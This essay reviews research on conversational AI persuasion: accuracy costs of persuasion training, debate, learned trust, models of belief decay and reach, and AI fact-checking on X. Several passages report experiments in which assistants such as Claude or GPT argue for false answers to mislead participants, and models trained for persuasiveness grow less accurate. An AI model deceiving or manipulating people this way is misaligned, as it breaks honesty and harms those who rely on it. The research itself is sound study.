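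Making a model more persuasive can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), fact-checks rated 81% of the AI's claims accurate overall. Training that rewarded persuasive replies raised persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Telling the most persuasive models to pack their replies with information also made them less accurate.

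The same experiments give some evidence that truthful systems needn't be weak persuaders. Another kind of training, supervised fine-tuning, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points with no detectable effect on persuasion. A developer who cares about accuracy may be able to improve it without making the model much less persuasive, but one who rewards a model only for changing minds should expect it to become less accurate.

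### Where a truth advantage appears

Jones and colleagues tested whether true claims persuade better than false ones, using questions with definite answers, mostly in physics, probability and logic. People answered 30 questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Experiments 1 to 3 used GPT-4.5, and Experiment 4 used GPT-5.

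The researchers pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments, using only those in which the assistant disagreed with the participant and its past accuracy could not reveal the answer. The assistant persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The difference in the log-odds of persuasion is 0.55, which is not the same as moving a listener's belief by 0.55.

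The preregistered tests gave weaker support. In Experiment 1, the assistant did slightly better with false answers than with true ones, at 82% against 76%, but the difference could easily be chance. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with falsehoods, a difference just short of statistical significance. Human persuaders in the same experiment did clearly better with the truth, at 65% against 33%.

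Most of the advantage depended on how sure the listener was. According to the fitted model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their initial answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were confidently right and resisted a false argument. Confidence made much less difference to people who were wrong.

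So the advantage protects true beliefs people already hold firmly, but does little for people who are unsure. Most residents who ask a chatbot about their pipes are unsure. Confidence was also a poor guide to the truth, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

True answers were more persuasive than false ones only in conversation. When the assistant stated an answer without giving reasons, people were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. This fits the hope that discussion exposes weak arguments, but other explanations are possible.

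The assistant sometimes gave up when it had to defend something false. Removing the 12 conversations where this happened reduces the difference from 0.55 to 0.43, just below the threshold for significance. Jones and colleagues point out that a participant's good argument may have made the assistant give up, in which case those conversations belong in the test.

A more serious possibility is that a model argues better for the answer it would have given without an assigned side. On these questions, that answer was nearly always the true one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' own leanings on subjective questions and found that they persuaded better when arguing for positions they already favoured. Since subjective questions have no agreed right answer, truth can't explain that result. If the same thing happened in Jones and colleagues' experiments, the advantage belongs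 to whatever view a developer has trained into the model, which could be false.

Human persuaders provide some evidence that truth itself helps. When they had to argue for the right answer, people who had originally chosen the wrong one succeeded 57% of the time, about as often as those who had known the right one all along (55%). But people also seem to be bad at lying. On the final question, they succeeded 43% of the time with a false answer they had originally chosen, and only 26% of the time with one they had originally rejected. If models don't share this difficulty, the advantage that true claims have among human persuaders may not carry over to AI.

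### Reading both sides at once

Debaters, unlike persuaders who work alone, have to answer an opponent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose the statement they believed before and after reading the debate, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

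In the debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one statement, which was true for some participants and false for others. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. We would expect this if a lone persuader is about equally convincing whether its claim is true or false, as Costello and colleagues found. The improvement in the debates suggests that true claims gain an advantage when each side has to respond to the other in front of the same reader.

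The evidence for this is still fairly thin. The debate group started ten points lower than the comparison group, so part of its rise may have been a return toward chance. The two groups finished only nine points apart, and 58% accuracy on a two-option question is not much better than guessing.

The results look better when people vote as a group. When Carro and colleagues took the majority answer in groups of readers, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had earlier compared two-sided debate with one-sided advice, using difficult claims about COVID-19 and participants with different prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues improved on its design by showing each person only one debate, so that one debate could not affect judgments about another.

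Both sides in the debates also used the same model and had the same number of turns. If persuasion depends on how many claims a side makes, the result may differ when one side can say three times as much.

### Learning which assistant to trust

Even if true claims persuade no better than false ones in any single conversation, residents could do well in the long run if they learned to ignore systems that mislead them. Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to do this. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer.

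| Assistant's record | Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | Participants never learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong every time | 61% | 89% |

People adjusted their trust only when they found out the right answers, and even then most of them still followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row.

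Participants had been unsure about the fifth question, which might have made them easy to persuade. Experiment 3 instead used the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it persuaded participants 67% of the time if it had been right on earlier questions and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not significant.

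People in the no-feedback groups resisted false arguments more than true ones in the early conversations, when they felt sure of their own answers. But they seem to have concluded only that the assistant was wrong about that question, and they trusted it just as much on the next one. Even people who got feedback couldn't tell whether a bad assistant was making honest mistakes or trying to mislead them.

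Liu and colleagues found more learning than Jones and colleagues did. Over ten questions, the share of people who went along with a deceptive Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while compliance with a truthful Claude did not fall significantly. Participants who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one complied less afterwards, at an average of 60.5%, down from 72.6%. Liu and colleagues' participants may have learned more because they knew more to begin with. They could answer 70% of the questions without help, which gave them more chances to notice Claude's deception, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants got only about half of theirs right.

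A resident who asks about lead will probably seldom learn whether the answer was right. She can't see or taste lead, and a laboratory result may arrive long after she has voted, if it arrives at all. Residents may therefore not discover which AI system is reliable, and they may trust an unreliable one just as much. According to Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

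### When the false side gets more conversations

A small advantage per conversation can disappear if the false side has more conversations. With the a and b defined earlier, truth gains on average only if

false conversations per truthful conversation < a ÷ b

Costello and colleagues' results give rough values for a and b. The table converts the average changes they found into log-odds for someone who starts at even odds. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that every conversation moves a person as much as the first.

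| Truthful side | False side | a | b | False conversations that one truthful conversation can offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 0.45 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.11 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | GPT-4o, free to invent | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.9 |

True claims persuade better than false ones by a comfortable margin only if both sides follow the instruction to be accurate. Someone who wants to mislead the town has no reason to follow it, and GPT-4o is no more persuasive when it keeps to accurate claims than when it is free to make things up.

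Suppose an untruthful system talks to each resident twice for every conversation she has with a truthful one. At these values, each round of three conversations lowers her log-odds on the truth by about 0.52. After nine rounds, a resident who began at even odds is 99% sure that her water is safe, even though she has heard the truthful system's full case nine times. Extra AI conversations cost very little to run, so a ratio of two to one is easy to imagine.

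People may not add up evidence in this way. Many participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments simply switched to the assistant's answer. Suppose residents who disagree with an AI system adopt its answer 81% of the time when it is right and 71% when it is wrong, and keep their own answer when it agrees with them. If truthful and false conversations are equally common and come in random order, then in the long run about 53% of residents will hold the true answer at any given time. With two false conversations for every truthful one, only about 36% will. Beliefs don't converge in either case, because residents keep switching for as long as the conversations continue. More conversations won't raise these long-run shares, because each one largely replaces the effect of those before it.

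### What people pass on

How often people encounter each side's claims also depends on what others repeat, and here truth did have a large advantage. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no clear change.

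The gap remained even among people whose private beliefs had not moved in the chatbot's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a truthful conversation may reach more people secondhand than a misleading one, which would raise the share of exposures that are truthful even if the truthful system did nothing more.

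Nobody published these posts, although earlier research has found that stated intentions to share are a reasonable guide to what people do online. A more important limit is that this advantage depends on people caring about their reputations. An automated account has no reputation to lose, and whoever runs it can post the false side as often as they like.

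## Estimate how long the effects last and how many people they reach

The ratios above, which compare truthful conversations with false ones, assume that each conversation keeps its full effect until the next one. The convergence theorems assume this too, so they don't describe people who forget or slide back to their old opinions.

Deadlines and changing questions limit how close people get to the truth, even if they forget nothing. At one item a week, a resident who starts at even odds on the pipes gains about 1.05 in log-odds by the vote in week 13, reaching a belief of 74%. Suppose the town then turns to the site of a new landfill, and 13 weeks later to a school closure, each with its own evidence. On average, residents would reach about 74% on each question, well short of 99%, although they would converge to the truth on each one if they had unlimited time.

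### What is left after ten months

The longest follow-up of people persuaded by conversational AI comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In its first three studies, people discussed a British policy question with an AI or a human persuader. The researchers asked them about the same question again in September 2026, and 2,782 people answered, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten).

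| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size but was still detectable, while the humans' effect was not. In a fourth study, AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect.

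The follow-up was not preregistered. People who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human returned at similar rates, so dropout probably doesn't explain AI's remaining lead.

Earlier follow-ups were shorter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, arguments against conspiracy theories reduced people's belief in them, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The effect of refuting a specific false claim may therefore last longer than a change of opinion about policy, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

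It is harder to find out how long false persuasion lasts, because researchers such as Costello and colleagues promptly correct the people they mislead. Older psychological research gives some reason for concern. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that false claims keep influencing people's reasoning after a retraction, and that repeating a claim makes it seem more accurate.

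### A model in which effects fade

A small extension of the town example shows how fading affects the long run. Let x be a resident's log-odds on the truth, and let δ be the share of x that fades each month. Each exposure to one side's case raises or lowers x by a fixed amount.

x next month = (1 − δ) × x this month + truthful pushes − false pushes

Suppose each push is 0.5 and δ is 0.3. A single truthful push is then worth 0.5 at first, 0.35 a month later and 0.245 the month after that. Her belief settles where each month's net push exactly replaces what fades:

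long-run x = (monthly truthful pushes − monthly false pushes) ÷ δ

With one truthful exposure and two false ones a month, the net push is −0.5 and x settles at −0.5/0.3, or about −1.67, which corresponds to a 16% belief in the truth. Equal numbers of truthful and false exposures leave her at 50%. Three truthful exposures against two false ones take her to 84%, and she stays there for as long as the exposures continue. The table also shows results for a slower and a faster rate of fading.

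| Exposures each month | δ = 0.17 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 truthful, 2 false | 5% | 16% | 30% |
| 2 truthful, 2 false | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 truthful, 2 false | 95% | 84% | 70% |
| Time to cover nine-tenths of the distance | 12 months | 6.5 months | 2.5 months |

In this model, a steady rate of exposure keeps belief at a fixed level and never brings it to certainty. At a δ of 0.3, keeping a resident at 99% would take nearly three more truthful exposures than false ones every month, indefinitely. If all exposures stopped, half the effect would be gone in about two months.

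So far, residents in the model drift back toward even odds. In the experiments, people drifted back toward the views of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade, so a more realistic model would return each resident to her own starting point. This change doesn't affect a resident who starts at 50%, but one who starts at 1% and gets three truthful exposures for every two false ones now settles at about 5% instead of 84%. In the original example, she would eventually have reached the truth.

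Because effects fade, whoever speaks last also has an advantage. If a conversation keeps a seventh of its effect after ten months, as the AI conversations did in the follow-up, one false conversation just before the vote cancels about seven equally strong truthful ones from ten months earlier. A truthful system that informed the town well in January would have to repeat much of that work in October.

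### Which numbers come from data

The push is a reasonable size for a single conversation, since it is close to the values calculated earlier for GPT-4o, 0.45 when it was accurate and 0.49 when it was free to invent claims. A headline or a short post would presumably have a smaller effect.

The two outer values of δ come from the follow-ups. In one study, the effect shrank by about 60% in the first month, which gives 0.6. In the other, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, which gives 0.17 if it faded at a steady rate. The middle value, 0.3, is a compromise. No single rate fits both studies, because at 0.6 a month practically nothing would remain after ten months. The simplest explanation is that most of the effect disappears quickly and the rest fades slowly, though the two studies also used different AI models and participants. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues,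 2025) describes an earlier experiment with the same pattern, in which about half of the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest lasted up to a month.

The long-run outcome depends on whether the slow part ever disappears. Suppose a tenth of each push is permanent and the rest fades at 0.3 a month. Three truthful exposures against two false ones would then take a resident from even odds to 99% confidence in the truth in a little over five years. One truthful exposure against two false ones would make her just as sure of the falsehood in the same time. A permanent residue would therefore restore accumulation, but in favour of whichever side pushes harder. Ten months of data isn't enough to distinguish a permanent residue from a slow fade.

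The model also assumes that pushes add up, which Baum and colleagues tried to test. In 2017 they had some people read one partisan article about legalising marijuana and others read two, a week apart. They found no reliable evidence that two articles had more effect than one. But each combination of articles had at most 148 readers, so the estimate was extremely imprecise. The effect of two Fox News articles could have been anything from about −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. They calculated that a conclusive experiment would need unrealistically many participants.

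In some smaller experiments that they review, a second exposure added less than the first, or nothing. If that is typical, repeated exposure can move people less, in either direction, than it does in the model.

Repetition can even backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about human-caused climate change. Among people with an unfavourable view of scientific authority, repetition made the messages harder to understand and more tiring to read, and reduced support for measures against climate change. Among those with a favourable view, it had the opposite effects. In the equation, the term for the same truthful messages would then be positive for some residents and negative for others.

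Using the same fade rate δ for both sides is another assumption. If the effects of truthful cases faded at 0.17 a month and those of false ones at 0.3, a resident who heard one truthful case and two false ones each month would settle at about 40% instead of 16%. With the rates swapped, she would settle below 2%. We don't know which is closer to reality because nobody has tracked the effects of true and false persuasion side by side for months. Nobody has measured how many truthful and false exposures a typical person gets in a month either, and the result depends on the difference between the two.

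### Whether people learn to judge for themselves

If questions keep changing, what people learn about one soon stops being useful. People would be better off if talking to a truthful AI also taught them to recognise false claims on their own.

Rani and colleagues looked for this kind of learning in 67 people over a month. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot running GPT-4o, and judged them again. Each person then judged new items alone. The researchers had tested the chatbot beforehand and removed the items it got wrong, so this is a rare study of an AI that was almost always right.

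Discussing items with the chatbot raised people's accuracy on those items by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started a conversation with a wrong answer changed it 81% of the time. But on new items that people judged alone right after these conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

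Rani and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of dependence on the AI, and the conversations partly support this. Participants agreed with the chatbot more often as the month went on, and some said they were becoming more passive. However, about a quarter of the participants came to think that the AI was teaching them, even as the group's unaided accuracy fell.

The study doesn't establish what caused the decline. It had no control group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session could explain the decline just as well. If people had lost a skill, it should also have been missing at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day. But accuracy at that point fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance. The sample was also small. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out, and the researchers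 excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

The study found no sign that three sessions with an accurate chatbot made people better at judging new items. A different style of conversation might help. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions did somewhat better on fake items afterwards, but slightly worse while the chatbot was helping them. If that holds up, a truthful AI could teach people to judge for themselves only by being less useful in the moment, and its developers have little commercial reason to choose that.

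### Who hears from truthful AI

A message that strongly affects each listener can still leave a town's average opinion almost unchanged if few people there hear it. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that reach usually matters more than persuasive power because reach varies much more. A popular message may reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one, but it is rarely a hundred times as persuasive.

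Suppose a conversation with a truthful AI moves people by 12.9 points and a tenth of a town has one. The town's average moves by about 1.3 points. A misleading post that moves people by only 3 points but reaches 60% of the town moves the average by 1.8 points.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries it surveyed. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. About a third of those who use chatbots for news, or roughly 3% of the public, ask them to assess how reliable a source is.

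These users are also not the people who most need correction. In the same survey, 18% of the heaviest news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who follow the news once a day. Of chatbot users, 44% trusted the news chatbots gave, compared with 17% of non-users. A resident who pays little attention to local news, or who suspects the chatbot has been captured, is unlikely to ask it about the pipes.

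People who do raise politics with an AI mostly want information. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 user messages about politics and found that users sought facts or explanations in 64.7% of them. This is a good sign for truthful AI among people who have a question, but it means the system usually provides information only when someone asks.

Persuaders can act before any long-run convergence occurs. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and both campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to text back and forth with the public. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that manipulated content about the war that began in Iran in February 2026 was far greater in volume and reach than in earlier conflicts. Neither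 source measures how many people these efforts persuaded.

Untruthful persuaders also face limits. Platforms can verify accounts and block automated ones. The conversations that moved opinion by 12.9 points lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Few voters would give an unknown texter that long. A truthful system faces the same limits when it tries to contact people who haven't asked for its help.

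### How far corrections travel

The social platform X provides the best field evidence on AI corrections because anyone there can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and other users can read the reply. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 requests to Grok from its first months on the platform, March to May 2025. About 18% asked it to verify something.

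Grok's median response time was under three minutes, but people who wanted a claim verified typically asked roughly six hours after the post appeared. The median reply got 44 views and no likes or reposts, so most replies probably reached few people besides the person who asked. More than three-quarters of users asked Grok only once. These figures are early, and habits may have changed since.

Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to posts, reaches more people because a note appears directly under the post. Volunteers rate each proposed note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too.

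Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since then. In June 2026, a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown, and its notes received 55% of all note views. Much of this was new coverage, since 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI.

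Even so, corrections reach a small part of what people read. Over those four weeks, about 683,000 posts drew enough suspicion from users to enter the largest list open to AI writers. These posts accounted for about 8% of all post views on X. By the paper's figures, the leading AI writer got notes displayed on roughly 3,600 of them, or one in 190. Many of the rest may not have needed correction, but some surely did.

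Notes also tend to come late. In Bobek and colleagues' data from 2025, the median wait was 21 hours for posts that eventually got a helpful note. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If three-quarters of a post's readers see it before the note appears, and its later audience also falls by 46%, the note reduces the total audience by only about 12%. AI writers will probably shorten the wait, though in June 2026 half of the posts on the largest list were already more than three hours old when they entered it.

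A well-written correction may still go unseen. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful. But X showed 13% of the AI notes to the public, compared with 18% of the human notes. At the time, X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

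### From reach to belief

None of these studies of X asked readers what they believed. Views, reposts and helpfulness ratings are only indirect evidence of belief, since a person may decline to repost a claim and still think it true. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) distinguishes experiments, which have found that seeing a note reduces belief in the false claim, from field studies, which have found that notes reduce reposting.

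The most direct evidence on whether AI fact-checks change beliefs comes from a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). The AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This shows that a fact-check can work on people who read it, but the researchers put the fact-checks in front of participants, and X usually doesn't do that for its users.

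Renault and colleagues also studied nearly 1.7 million requests for fact-checks on X in 2025, addressed to Grok or Perplexity's bot. These bots were less reliable than the truthful AI in the long-run exposure argument. On a sample of 100 posts, they agreed with human fact-checkers 55% and 58% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. The versions of Grok that developers could use directly did better than the bot on X, and newer models may have closed the gap.

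The people asking for fact-checks had also begun to divide by party. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. When both bots rated the same post, they gave opposite verdicts 14% of the time. In the survey experiment, telling people that a fact-check came from Grok made Republicans and Democrats respond to it differently, while naming Perplexity had no such effect. Wider use of AI fact-checking could therefore give more residents an answer about their pipes, but they might get different answers or believe the same answer to different degrees.
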